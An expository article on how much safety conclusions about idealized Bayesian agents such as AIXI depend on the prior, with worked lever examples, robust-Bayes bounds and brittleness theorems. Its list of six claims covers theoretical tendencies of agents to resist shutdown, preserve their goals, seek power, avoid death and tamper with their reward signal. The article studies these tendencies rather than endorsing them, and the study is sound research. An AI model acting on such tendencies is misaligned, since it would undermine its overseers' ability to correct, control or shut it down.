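# How sensitive safety conclusions about idealized agents are to the choice of prior

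## Idealized agents, the claims made about them, and three different priors

In AI theory, an idealized agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker with unlimited computing power. It assigns probabilities to hypotheses about how the world works, updates them on evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. AI safety researchers prove theorems about such agents to learn what very capable machines might do. Several of the field's best-known worries are claims about these agents, including that a capable agent would protect its goals from change and would gather power whatever its goals were.

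Any such agent must have a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, before its first observation. By definition, this prior cannot come from evidence. Theorists often choose one because it looks neutral or because it makes a proof tractable. Whether a theorem's conclusion would hold under a different prior depends on the conclusion.

### The agent, its environment and its beliefs

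In the standard model, the agent takes an action at each time step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. The model places very few restrictions on that rule. An environment may respond to an action the agent took a million steps earlier, and it may contain traps, which are situations that limit the available reward and that the agent can never leave.

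Since the loop can run forever, the sum of rewards could be infinite, and theorists get around this by discounting later rewards. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the common geometric form, in which the value of a policy at time $t$ is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\right]$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ keeps the value between 0 and 1 as well. A $\gamma$ close to 1 makes the agent patient. Rewards more than $H$ steps away have a total weight of $\gamma^{H}$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the agent puts less than 1% of the weight on rewards after 459 steps.

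An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. A Bayesian agent does not know it, and works instead with a class of candidate environments. It gives each candidate $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$ and predicts with the mixture $\xi$, the average of all the candidates by weight. After a history $h$, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}, \qquad \xi(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

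where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ would have produced the observations and rewards in $h$, given the actions in it. Candidates that predicted the history well gain weight at the expense of those that predicted it badly.

In an invented example, an agent has two levers and considers two possible environments. The steady lever gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull in both environments. The uncertain lever gives a reward of either 1 or nothing. Its probability of giving the reward is 0.8 in the generous environment and 0.2 in the stingy one. If the agent gives the generous environment a weight of $p$, the mixture's probability of a reward from the uncertain lever is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p)$, or $0.2 + 0.6p$, which is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$. If an agent with that prior pulls the uncertain lever and gets a reward, the generous environment's weight rises to $0.5 \times 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8$, and a second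 reward raises it to 0.94. An agent that started at $p = 0.1$ would move to 0.31 and then 0.64 after the same two rewards. The gap between the two agents widens from 0.4 to 0.49 after the first reward, then narrows to 0.30 after the second and would be 0.11 after a third. Each reward multiplies the odds of the generous environment by four, whatever the agent's prior, so a long enough run of rewards brings both agents close to certainty that they are in the generous environment.

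People usually don't worry much about priors because the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate. For prediction, a theorem supports this. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states that the expected squared distance between the mixture's predictions and the true probabilities, summed over all time, is at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment. The bound is 0.69 for a weight of one half and only 13.8 for a weight of one in a million.

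But the agent's actions determine what it observes. Suppose it starts at $p = 0.1$ and cares only about its next reward. Under these weights, the uncertain lever has an expected reward of 0.26, while the steady lever gives a certain 0.5, so the agent pulls the steady lever. That lever gives the same reward in both environments, so the agent learns nothing about which one it is in. Its weights stay at 0.1 and 0.9 forever, even if the environment is in fact generous. Its on-policy predictions, meaning those about the histories its own actions produce, are still perfect. A wrong prior can therefore do lasting damage to an agent's actions without damaging these predictions, which is why safety conclusions can be sensitive to a choice that hardly matters in ordinary statistics.

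### From program length to AIXI

The two-lever agent had a short list of candidates. To model an agent that could cope with nearly anything, theorists want a list that covers nearly every possibility and a principled way to weight the candidates. They usually give more weight to simpler candidates, meaning those that a shorter computer program can describe.

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ on a universal machine, a fixed reference computer that can simulate every other. The *Treatise of Universal Induction* illustrates this with two thousand-digit numbers, one random and the other all 9s. "One thousand 9s in a row" fully describes the second, while the random number has no description much shorter than itself. Programs can also describe environments, so environments have complexities too. The standard universal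 prior gives each environment $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Every environment in the class therefore gets some weight, and one whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth as much.

Ray Solomonoff, who founded this branch of mathematics in the 1960s, had reached the same prior, up to constant factors, by a different route. In his construction, the universal machine runs a program made of random coin flips, so a particular program of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$. The prior probability of a sequence of observations is the chance that a random program outputs it.

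Both depend on the choice of universal machine. A program written for one machine can run on another through an interpreter of fixed length, so complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant. That bound is usually good enough for prediction but not for action, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows by constructing universal priors that make an agent misbehave drastically.

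The agent they had in mind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It joins Solomonoff's prior to the loop of actions and rewards, and one can state it as a procedure:

1. List every program that could serve as an environment, which is to say every program that reads actions and writes observations and rewards.
2. Give each program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$.
3. Strike out the programs whose output disagrees with the history so far. The rest keep their relative weights.
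4. For every possible policy, average the discounted reward over the remaining programs. Take the action that the best policy gives, add the result to the history, and go back to step 3.

In symbols AIXI is simply the policy with the highest value in the mixture $\xi$, when $\xi$ comes from a universal prior.

Nobody can build it, because the list is infinite and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program has stalled for good or will eventually produce more output. Since some programs stall, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. An assignment with such a shortfall is a semimeasure, and what the missing probability means matters for one of the claims below.

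AIXI cannot be built, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an upper bound. Superintelligent systems may be very different from what we would extrapolate from today's, but a theoretical limit holds for all of them. The paper compares the theory to thermodynamics, which constrains every engine without specifying how to build one. AIXI is also useful for studying safety, because if an agent with unlimited computing power still behaves badly, more computing power would not fix the problem. Theorists use the model to design agents as well. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) starts from an AIXI-style agent and has it hand control to a mentor whenever the value it expects drops too low.

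The comparison with thermodynamics is generous, though, because AIXI's optimality depends on its prior, whereas Carnot's limit on the efficiency of engines does not depend on anyone's beliefs. As Genewein and colleagues say, AIXI earns the most reward on average across environments, weighted by the universal prior, but not in every environment. They also note that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world, since it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. They add that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system meant to work in ours. A theorem about AIXI is thus about an agent together with its prior, and it applies to real systems by analogy.

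### Six claims

The conclusions whose sensitivity is in question are these.

- The agent explores too little: according to Leike and Hutter, acting on any universal prior fails to produce enough exploration, and the bias in the prior can last forever.
- It keeps its goals: Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove that an agent free to rewrite itself will in effect leave itself alone, provided it foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goals.
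- It seeks power: *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) argues that for most goals an agent might have, the best course of action keeps its options open.
- It accepts shutdown if it is unsure enough about what humans want, and resists if it is sure.
- It avoids death, at least when rewards are never negative and one reads the missing probability in a semimeasure as a chance of dying, an interpretation that Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine and question.
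- It tampers with its reward, seizing control of the signal instead of doing the task that the signal was meant to measure.

### Whose prior, and about what

The claims do not all rest on the same prior, so before replacing "the prior" in a claim, we need to identify which one it uses. There are three: the agent's prior over environments, the agent's prior over what humans want, and an outside analyst's prior over which goals the agent has. For example, a warehouse robot is uncertain whether the floor ahead is slippery, which is a question about its environment. It may also be uncertain whether the manager wants the boxes sorted by size or by destination. A safety inspector, in turn, may not know what goal the robot's training gave it.

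A modeller can always write the agent's two priors as one by treating the manager's wishes as a hidden fact about the environment, but the agent still needs different evidence to update each part. The robot won't learn how the manager wants the boxes sorted from more experience with slippery floors. AIXI receives its reward as a number at every step and has no separate concept of what anybody wants. An agent that is uncertain about human wishes typically gets no such number and has to infer the wishes from what people say and do.

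The analyst's prior differs in who holds it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a prior over how the world responds to actions, the state of the world when the agent becomes available, and the reward function that represents its designer's preferences. Their purpose is to define when an agent's performance counts as catastrophic, and they argue that a fair test needs the beliefs of the designer or a third party. The designer installed the agent's own prior, they reason, so it is part of what is being evaluated. For this purpose, they therefore reject the common reading that the prior belongs to the agent, for which they cite work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues from 2016.

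An agent that maximizes expected reward always appears optimal when judged by its own prior, even if it forgoes reward under another. In the lever example, the short-sighted agent with $p = 0.1$ pulls the steady lever and, under its own prior, gives up nothing. An observer who assigns probability 0.9 to the generous environment values the uncertain lever at $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$ and concludes that the agent forgoes 0.24 on every pull.

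Marklund and colleagues further divide the designer's uncertainty into empirical uncertainty, about how the world works, and specification uncertainty, about which program is the right one. Even a designer who knew all the facts would need time to write them out as a program, and would have specification uncertainty until then. They place uncertainty about human preferences entirely in the second category, because they assume people could spell out their own preferences given enough time. That is a strong assumption, and someone who doubts that people have settled preferences will not accept it. Marklund and colleagues' prior also doesn't exactly fit any of the three. An outsider holds it, as with the inspector's prior, but it is partly about what humans want. So for any prior in a safety argument, one has to ask both who holds it and what it is about.

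What it means for a conclusion to be sensitive to the prior depends on whose prior changes. Changing an agent's prior produces a different agent, which may act differently, while changing the analyst's prior alters only the forecast of which agent we are likely to face.

Four of the six claims depend on the agent's prior over environments. Exploration is the clearest case, because whether an untried action looks worth trying depends on how much weight the prior gives to environments that reward it. The result on goal-keeping requires the agent to believe that what the world does next doesn't depend on how the agent has rewritten itself, a condition Everitt and colleagues call modification independence. This condition, which they describe as mainly a technical assumption, restricts the prior because it excludes any world that responds to the agent's self-modifications, such as one where people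 inspect the agent's code and react to what they find. Fear of death depends on how much weight the prior gives to environments that stop. Reward tampering depends on which hypotheses about the source of the reward have weight, since an agent has a reason to seize the signal only if it thinks the signal itself is what counts.

The shutdown claim depends on the agent's prior over what humans want. If the agent is already certain what they want, it learns nothing about their wishes when a human tries to switch it off.

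Power-seeking is the awkward case because the two arguments for it depend on different priors. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* uses a distribution over reward functions to represent "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", where "our" refers to the analyst. The agents in that paper know their environment and their goal. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that AIXI's drive to maximize reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give. That argument concerns a single agent with a known goal, and it depends on what AIXI believes it would gain from power, which in turn depends on its prior over environments. Evidence that one argument is robust is therefore not evidence that the other is.

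### What it means to survive

The claim that a conclusion still holds under a different prior can mean three things, and the lever example is enough to distinguish them. The agent still cares only about its next reward, so it prefers the steady lever whenever $0.2 + 0.6p$ is less than that lever's reward.

If the steady lever paid 0.9, the agent would choose it under every prior, because the uncertain lever's chance of paying never exceeds 0.8. At the original payoff of 0.5, the agent is indifferent between the levers only when $p$ is exactly one half, so any change from that prior, however small, would give it a preference.

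The conclusion that the agent prefers the steady lever, still at a payoff of 0.5, falls in between. It holds for every prior in a stated class, in this case all priors with $p$ below one half. Much of the useful theory is of this kind. The value of such a result depends on how wide the class is and whether there is reason to think the relevant prior belongs to it. The class may be very wide, such as all priors that give the true environment some positive weight. The prediction bound of $\ln(1/w)$ holds throughout that class, though it weakens as the weight shrinks, and a central guarantee in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* also depends on the weight of the true environment. The class may instead be a neighbourhood of one favoured prior, such as a contamination class, which contains every prior made by mixing a small share of another prior into the favoured one.

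## Classes of priors and the bounds they give

Statisticians have worked with neighbourhoods of a prior for half a century, under the name of robust Bayesian analysis. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* describes it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst replaces the single prior with a class of priors, applies Bayes' rule to every member, and reports the lowest and highest answers. For example, if a doctor finds that the probability of an infection ranges from 0.93 to 0.97 across the class, the choice of prior hardly matters, but if it ranges from 0.2 to 0.97, the data have not settled the question.

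*Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions* (Cozman, 2013) gives several reasons for using a class of distributions. A person may lack the time or confidence to state exact probabilities, a group of experts may disagree, or a modeller may want to know how much error a simplification introduces. Another reason applies to idealized agents. Theorists chose the universal prior rather than eliciting it from an expert, and a neighbourhood around it represents other priors they could have chosen.

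In a 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, Peter Walley went further and treated the whole set of priors as the agent's belief, without assuming that any one of them is correct. An agent with such a belief, called a credal set, needs a new decision rule. In ordinary robust analysis, the agent has one prior, and the class represents the analyst's doubt about which one.

### Three neighbourhoods

The contamination class is the usual starting point. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, write its members as $(1-\varepsilon)\pi + \varepsilon q$, where $\pi$ is the base prior, $q$ is the contaminating prior, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of error in the base prior that the analyst considers possible. A hypothesis can lose at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its base weight, and one with no base weight can gain up to $\varepsilon$.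 In Cozman's example, a program that diagnoses car faults has a base prior that gives a probability of 0.75 that the battery is old. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that probability can be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

The total-variation class contains every prior that gives every event a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the base prior's. It is wider than the contamination class of the same size (Sprungk 2020, *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*) because it also contains priors that rule out something the base prior allows.

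The density-ratio class limits odds instead of probabilities. In its simplest form, it contains every prior whose odds between any two hypotheses are within a factor $k$ of the base prior's odds. The table shows all three classes applied to the two-lever agent, with a base prior that gives equal weight to the generous and stingy environments.

| Class | Size | Weight of the generous environment | Can add a hypothesis that had no weight | Can remove a hypothesis |
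|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | ε = 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | Yes | No |
| Total variation | ε = 0.1 | 0.40 to 0.60 | Yes | Yes, if its weight was at most 0.1 |
| Density ratio | k = 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | No | No |

The density-ratio class is convenient because data multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the same factor under every prior. If the odds under two priors differ by a factor of two, the posterior odds also differ by a factor of two, after any amount of data.

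Changing the universal machine changes complexities by at most a constant, so the resulting prior stays inside a density-ratio class. But a constant of 100 bits lets the odds change by a factor of up to $2^{200}$, which hardly restricts anything. The class also cannot represent the possibility that the base prior left something out, and representing that requires a contamination class.

### The range of a posterior probability

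Peter Huber worked out in 1973 how far contamination can move a posterior probability. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) restate the result and give a short proof in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict*.

Let $m$ be the probability that the base prior gave to the data, and let $P$ be the base prior's posterior probability for some event $A$. The contaminating prior also gave the data some probability. Let $s$ be the part of it that comes from hypotheses inside $A$, and $t$ the part from hypotheses outside $A$. By Bayes' rule, the contaminated posterior is

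$$P_\varepsilon(A) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m\,P + \varepsilon s}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon (s+t)}$$

This fraction rises with $s$ and falls with $t$. To make it as large as possible, one puts all of the contamination on whichever hypothesis inside $A$ predicted the data best. To make it as small as possible, one does the same with the best predictor outside $A$. Writing $L_A$ and $L_{\bar A}$ for the probabilities that those two hypotheses gave to the data, the bounds are

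$$\text{upper} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m\,P + \varepsilon L_A}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon L_A}, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m\,P}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon L_{\bar A}}$$

*Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities* (Wasserman and Kadane, 1990) gives an upper bound that covers many other classes of priors, and the conditions under which it is exact.

Suppose the two-lever agent, with equal weights, has pulled the uncertain lever three times and received three rewards. The probability of this is $0.8^3 = 0.512$ in the generous environment and $0.2^3 = 0.008$ in the stingy one, so $m = 0.26$ and the posterior probability of the generous environment is 0.985. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and contamination only from these two environments, the lower bound is 0.981 and the upper bound is 0.987. Before the data the range was 0.45 to 0.55, so three rewards have nearly removed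 the disagreement among the priors in the class.

If any environment can be a contaminant, the class includes one in which the uncertain lever pays on exactly the first three pulls and never again. That environment gives the data a probability of 1, which lowers the bound on the generous environment's posterior to $0.2304/0.334 = 0.69$. More rewards lower the bound further. After ten in a row, the base prior gives the generous environment a posterior above 0.99999, but a contaminant that pays exactly ten times reduces the lower bound to 0.33. After twenty, the bound is 0.05, so even though every pull has paid, some prior in the class gives a probability close to 1 that the generous environment is not the real one.

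The range widens as the ratio $L/m$ grows, which measures how much better the best contaminant predicted the data than the base prior did. Al-Labadi and Evans calculate this ratio for a coin with an unknown bias, using a base prior centred on a 0.2 chance of heads. When 20 flips gave 3 heads, the best alternative bias predicted the data only 1.42 times as well as the base prior. When 20 flips gave 17 heads, the ratio was 46,396. If we set $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in their formula for the contaminant's posterior weight, we get 1.4% in the first case and 99.8% in the second. Al-Labadi and Evans conclude that inferences are robust as long as the data do not conflict with the prior.

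That conclusion holds for coins but does not carry over to agents. Al-Labadi and Evans contaminate the prior only with other coins of fixed bias, whereas an environment can follow any script. The base prior gives the unsurprising sequence, like any other order with 3 heads, a probability of roughly 0.00015. A script listing the exact order of the 20 flips gives it a probability of 1, which is about 6,670 times as high. A contamination of 1% on that script would therefore grow to 98.5%, even though the prior and the data do not conflict.

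### Small changes of prior

Global ranges like these require the analyst to choose a class and search it for the worst member. Local sensitivity analysis avoids both tasks by measuring how fast the answer changes as a tiny share of $q$ is mixed into the base prior. For a posterior probability, this derivative is the ratio of the probability $q$ gave to the data to the probability the base prior gave, multiplied by $q$'s posterior minus the base prior's. In the lever example after three rewards, where $q$ is the environment that gives exactly three rewards, the derivative is $(1/0.26) \times (0 - 0.985) = -3.8$. A contamination of 1% lowers the probability of the generous environment by about 0.04, as the derivative implies.

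The derivative is a good approximation only while $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $m$, and $m$ shrinks as the history grows. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it gives a probability of 0.61, while the exact value is 0.69. After twenty rewards, with the matching contaminant, it gives a probability of about −16.

The answer also depends on how the two priors are combined. Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019), in *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, compare ordinary contamination, which averages two priors, with geometric contamination, which multiplies powers of them. They measure the curvature of the distance between the two posteriors at $\varepsilon = 0$, and a value near zero means the prior is robust. For one pair of priors on a coin's bias and 20 flips, the curvature was 0.33 under averaging and 3.01 under the geometric method.

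Derivatives have a more basic limitation when applied to behaviour. A probability moves smoothly as the prior changes, but an agent's preferred action stays the same until the prior reaches some threshold, so the derivative of the action is zero right up to the point where it switches.

### How much contamination a choice can tolerate

For claims about what an agent does, the threshold itself is the useful number. The bound below is a simple derivation, not a result from the literature, and concerns an agent choosing between actions $a$ and $b$. Let $V(a)$ be the value, under the base prior, of taking $a$ and then acting optimally, and define $V(b)$ likewise. Suppose $a$ is better by $D = V(a) - V(b)$. Now mix a contaminating environment into the prior with weight $\varepsilon$.

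1. After $a$, the agent can still follow the plan that was best under the base prior. This earns at least $(1-\varepsilon)V(a)$, since the contaminating environment cannot pay less than 0.
2. After $b$, no plan earns more than $(1-\varepsilon)V(b) + \varepsilon$, since the contaminating environment cannot pay more than 1.
3. The lead of $a$ over $b$ is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)D - \varepsilon$, which is positive exactly when

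$$\varepsilon < \frac{D}{1+D}$$

If any environment may serve as a contaminant, one possibility is an environment that never gives reward after $a$ and always gives full reward after $b$. The lead of $a$ over $b$ is then $(1-\varepsilon)D - \varepsilon$, which is positive only if $\varepsilon < D/(1+D)$. No better guarantee is therefore possible, and $D/(1+D)$ is the tolerance of the choice. A gap of $D = 0.2$ gives a tolerance of $0.2/1.2 = 1/6$, and the largest possible gap, 1, gives only one half.

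Gaps are often much smaller than that, particularly for patient agents. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that raises the next reward from 0 to 1 and changes nothing else has a gap of 0.01 and a tolerance of just under 1%, because a single reward carries only 1% of the total weight. The contaminating environment can affect far more of the weight, because it can withhold every later reward. The more patient an agent is, the more easily a small probability of a permanent loss can overturn its everyday preferences.

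Restricting the contaminants raises the tolerance. If no permitted environment can favour $b$ over $a$ by more than $G$, the same steps give a tolerance of $D/(D+G)$. The short-sighted lever agent with a weight of 0.1 on the generous environment prefers the steady lever by 0.24. Its tolerance against arbitrary contaminants is 0.19. If the only contaminants are the two original environments, $G$ is 0.3, the amount by which the generous environment favours the uncertain lever, and the tolerance rises to $0.24/0.54 = 0.44$.

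For total variation, a change of $\varepsilon$ in the prior can lower the value of $a$ and raise the value of $b$ by at most $\varepsilon$ each, so the agent's choice stays the same whenever $\varepsilon < D/2$, which is 0.1 for a gap of 0.2. For density ratios, the lever agent's preference stays the same for any factor $k$ below 9, because its odds on the generous environment are one to nine and it would need even odds to be indifferent.

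### Why data need not help

One might hope that an agent with plenty of experience could shrug off a contamination it started with. With $\xi$ as the base mixture and $\nu$ as the contaminating environment, Bayes' rule turns the initial weight $\varepsilon$ into the following after a history $h$:

$$\varepsilon_h = \frac{\varepsilon\,\nu(h)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\xi(h) + \varepsilon\,\nu(h)}$$

Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the base mixture gave the history a probability of $2^{-20}$ by treating it as 20 fair coin flips, and the contaminating environment predicted every step with certainty. The contaminating environment's weight then rises from 0.001 to $\varepsilon_h = 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 \times 2^{-20})$, which is about 0.999, so its predictions about the next action will determine what the agent does.

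The tolerance shrinks to match. In terms of odds, the earlier condition is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon) < D$. After the history $h$ it becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} < D\,\frac{\xi(h)}{\nu(h)}$$

where $D$ is now the gap at that point in the history. With a gap of 0.2 and the same 20 flips, the initial contamination would have to be below about one in five million.

An obvious objection is that this calculation picks the contaminant after seeing the history. If the contaminant is fixed beforehand and the base mixture's probabilities are right, the average of $\nu(h)/\xi(h)$ over all possible histories is at most 1, so the chance that this ratio reaches $2^{20}$ is at most $2^{-20}$.

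But a prior can contain many contaminants. Suppose it contains one scripted environment for each of the $2^{20}$ possible sequences of flips, so that one of them must match. The agent is protected because the scripts have to share the total weight of 0.001. If they share it equally, the matching script starts with $0.001 \times 2^{-20}$, and predicting the flips correctly only brings it back up to 0.001.

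A complexity penalty has the same effect. A program that reproduces 20 random bits usually has to contain them, which makes it about 20 bits longer and reduces its weight by a factor of about $2^{20}$. Without such a penalty, or a direct restriction on contaminants, the class of priors almost always allows any conclusion after a long history. Statisticians choose restrictions to suit their problems. Berger and Berliner consider contaminations that are symmetric with a single peak, and contaminations that leave the whole prior with a single peak. *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* describes such constraints as a way to vary the size of the class. Program length has to supply the restriction for environments, because they do not lie along a line on which a prior could have a single peak.

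A complexity penalty does not rule out every contaminant, because some don't need a memorized script. One example is an environment that agrees with the base mixture about everything the agent has done so far and differs only in what would follow an action the agent has never taken. Since $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$ at every step, its weight stays at exactly $\varepsilon$ however long the history grows. If that weight is enough to keep the agent from trying the action, the agent will never get evidence against the environment. The dogmatic prior works this way, by putting weight on an environment where any departure from one chosen policy leads to zero reward forever.

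### Brittleness and stability

Statisticians have also disagreed about how bad the worst case is. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) prove that arbitrarily small changes to a model can produce the largest possible changes in a posterior. They consider the problem of estimating a quantity, such as the mean of an unknown distribution, from independent draws recorded to finite precision.

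The first theorem allows each candidate distribution to shift by a tiny amount in total variation. It assumes that no candidate concentrates its probability on single points, which holds for most continuous models. If the measurements are precise enough, the posterior estimates across the shifted models cover the whole range that the quantity could have taken before any data came in, regardless of the number of draws.

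The second theorem concerns priors that agree on a finite list of features. The longer *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, by Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), applies it to a variable between 0 and 1. The statistician fixes a prior for the first $k$ moments (the mean, the mean square and so on) and leaves everything else open. As the measurements become more precise, the lowest possible posterior estimate of the mean approaches 0 and the highest approaches 1, however large $k$ is.

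An example in both papers shows how this happens. Two models describe a variable between 0 and 1, and in each a parameter $\theta$ moves the mean from low to high. The second model is the same as the first except that, for every $\theta$ below 0.999, the density is divided by a billion in a sliver around 0.5. The sliver is so narrow that the two models are almost the same distribution. But the only observation is 0.5, which is inside the sliver, so under the second model it strongly favors a $\theta$ of at least 0.999. The estimated mean is 0.5 under the first model and close to 1 under the second.

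The altered model looks contrived because someone had to know where the observation would fall. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in an update to *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, agree that this causes the brittleness, because the classical method computes its bounds after the data are in, and the data may have had very little probability under the worst prior. In their paper with Sullivan, they reply that worst priors in robust Bayesian analysis always depend on the data, so anyone who dismisses these results for that reason has to dismiss all of robust Bayesian analysis.

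They also test whether it helps to exclude models that make the data very improbable. In their example, the chance that a draw exceeds 0.75 is at most 0.5 before the data is seen. They then require every model to give the data a probability within a factor $\alpha$ of a reference value. With $\alpha = 1$, all models predict the data equally well, so the upper bound stays at 0.5 and nobody can learn anything. The upper bound rises to 0.8 with $\alpha = 2$ and to 0.99 with $\alpha = 10$. If the factor applies to each data point separately, even a small one compounds, and their formula gives an upper bound of 0.98 for a factor of 1.1 and 20 data points. Learning requires models to differ in how well they predicted the data, and someone choosing a prior adversarially can exploit the same differences.

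Sprungk's paper gives the case for stability. It holds the data fixed and proves that

$$d(\text{posteriors}) \le \frac{2}{Z}\,d(\text{priors})$$

where $d$ is the total-variation distance and $Z$ is the probability that the base prior gave to the data, on a scale where no hypothesis can exceed 1. A bound of this form, a constant times the size of the change, is what mathematicians call Lipschitz stability. For any given data, a small enough change of prior has a small effect on the posterior.

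Both results are correct, and they are compatible because they measure small changes differently. The first brittleness theorem compares models by their predictions over all possible data, so a change that is small overall can be very large at the observed data. Sprungk compares models at the observed data. The second brittleness theorem uses a class of priors that share some moments, and such priors can be far apart in total variation.

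For an agent with a long history, Sprungk's bound gives little reassurance. With $Z = 2^{-20}$ and a change of 0.001 in the prior, it allows the posteriors to differ by up to about 2,100, although no two distributions can differ by more than 1. The bound is informative only for changes below about one in two million. Sprungk acknowledges this pattern and shows that Bayesian inference does become more sensitive to the prior as data accumulate or become more accurate, so the pattern is not an artefact of the proof.

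Owhadi and colleagues accept that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. In their example, a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn from it lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the unfair coin is 0.91, and miscounting the coins in the bag by two makes almost no difference. A finite set of possible observations does not guarantee an agent the same robustness, because the coin flips are independent, whereas an environment can respond to everything that came before. The whole history then acts as a single observation from a set of possibilities that grows exponentially with time, which is why a script could take over after 20 flips.

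### When differing priors converge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, however, proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who watch the same sequence will eventually make nearly the same predictions about its entire future, provided that neither gives zero probability to an event that the other considers possible. If the second observer's prior gives positive probability to every event that the first's does, then the first is certain that the second's predictions will converge to the first's.

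Contamination meets this one-sided condition because the base prior keeps a weight of $1-\varepsilon$. If the history comes from the base mixture, a contaminated agent's predictions converge to those of an uncontaminated one. This convergence is not guaranteed in the total-variation class. When the base prior spreads its weight continuously over infinitely many hypotheses, Sprungk constructs a nearby prior that gives no weight to a small region around the truth. As data accumulate, the two posteriors concentrate on different hypotheses, and the distance between the posteriors approaches its maximum of 1.

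Contaminated predictions converge even though the lower bound in the lever example fell to 0.05 after twenty rewards. The two results are compatible because Blackwell and Dubins fix both priors before the data arrive, while the bound lets the analyst choose the contaminant afterwards. An eleventh reward refutes the environment that pays exactly ten times, but the analyst can then switch to one that pays exactly eleven times, so the range stays wide. Each contaminant eventually loses its influence, but there is no fixed time by which all of them have lost it, and an agent can enter a trap in the meantime.

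A little contamination can also improve a prior. Owhadi and colleagues describe a base prior that gives no weight to any distribution near the true one, so its posterior can never converge to the true distribution. Mixing in a share, however small, of a prior concentrated around the true distribution makes the posterior converge to it.

The convergence theorem's main limitation for agents is that it concerns only what the observers see. Two people watching an agent that always pulls the steady lever agree, in the theorem's sense, from the first pull. But if one gives the generous environment a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9, they will give the agent opposite advice about the untried lever, however long they watch.

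## Universal priors and the choice of machine

A universal prior ranks environments by program length, but that length depends on the choice of universal machine, so this kind of disagreement can still arise. Theorists long treated the choice as harmless because of a result called the invariance theorem.

### The invariance theorem

The proof uses the interpreters that let two universal machines, $U$ and $V$, run each other's programs. Putting $V$'s interpreter in front of the shortest $U$-program for a string $x$ gives a $V$-program for $x$, so the complexity of $x$ on $V$ exceeds its complexity on $U$ by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works in the other direction. If $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter, then for every $x$

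$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The constant $c$ depends on the two machines but not on $x$.

Changing the machine therefore adds little to the bound on a predictor's error. With $w = 2^{-K}$, the bound of $\ln(1/w)$ on a mixture's summed squared error is $0.69K$, so a machine that makes the true environment's program 100 bits longer raises the bound by 69 in total over an infinite future. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a version that does not assume a true environment. Loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. On any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor it contains by at most $-\log w$, where $w$ is that predictor's weight in the mixture.

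The constant also stays fixed as data accumulate. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, show that Solomonoff's distribution encodes data almost as briefly as any computable Bayesian model that satisfies mild conditions. The extra length depends on the model's description, not on the amount of data.

Sterkenburg warns against reading too much into this, because the order of the choices matters. If two machines are fixed first, the complexities per symbol converge as the sequence gets longer. But if the sequence is fixed first, then for any ratio there are two machines whose probabilities for that sequence differ by that ratio. An agent that has to act now is in the second situation, because its history is already fixed. Even for two fixed universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

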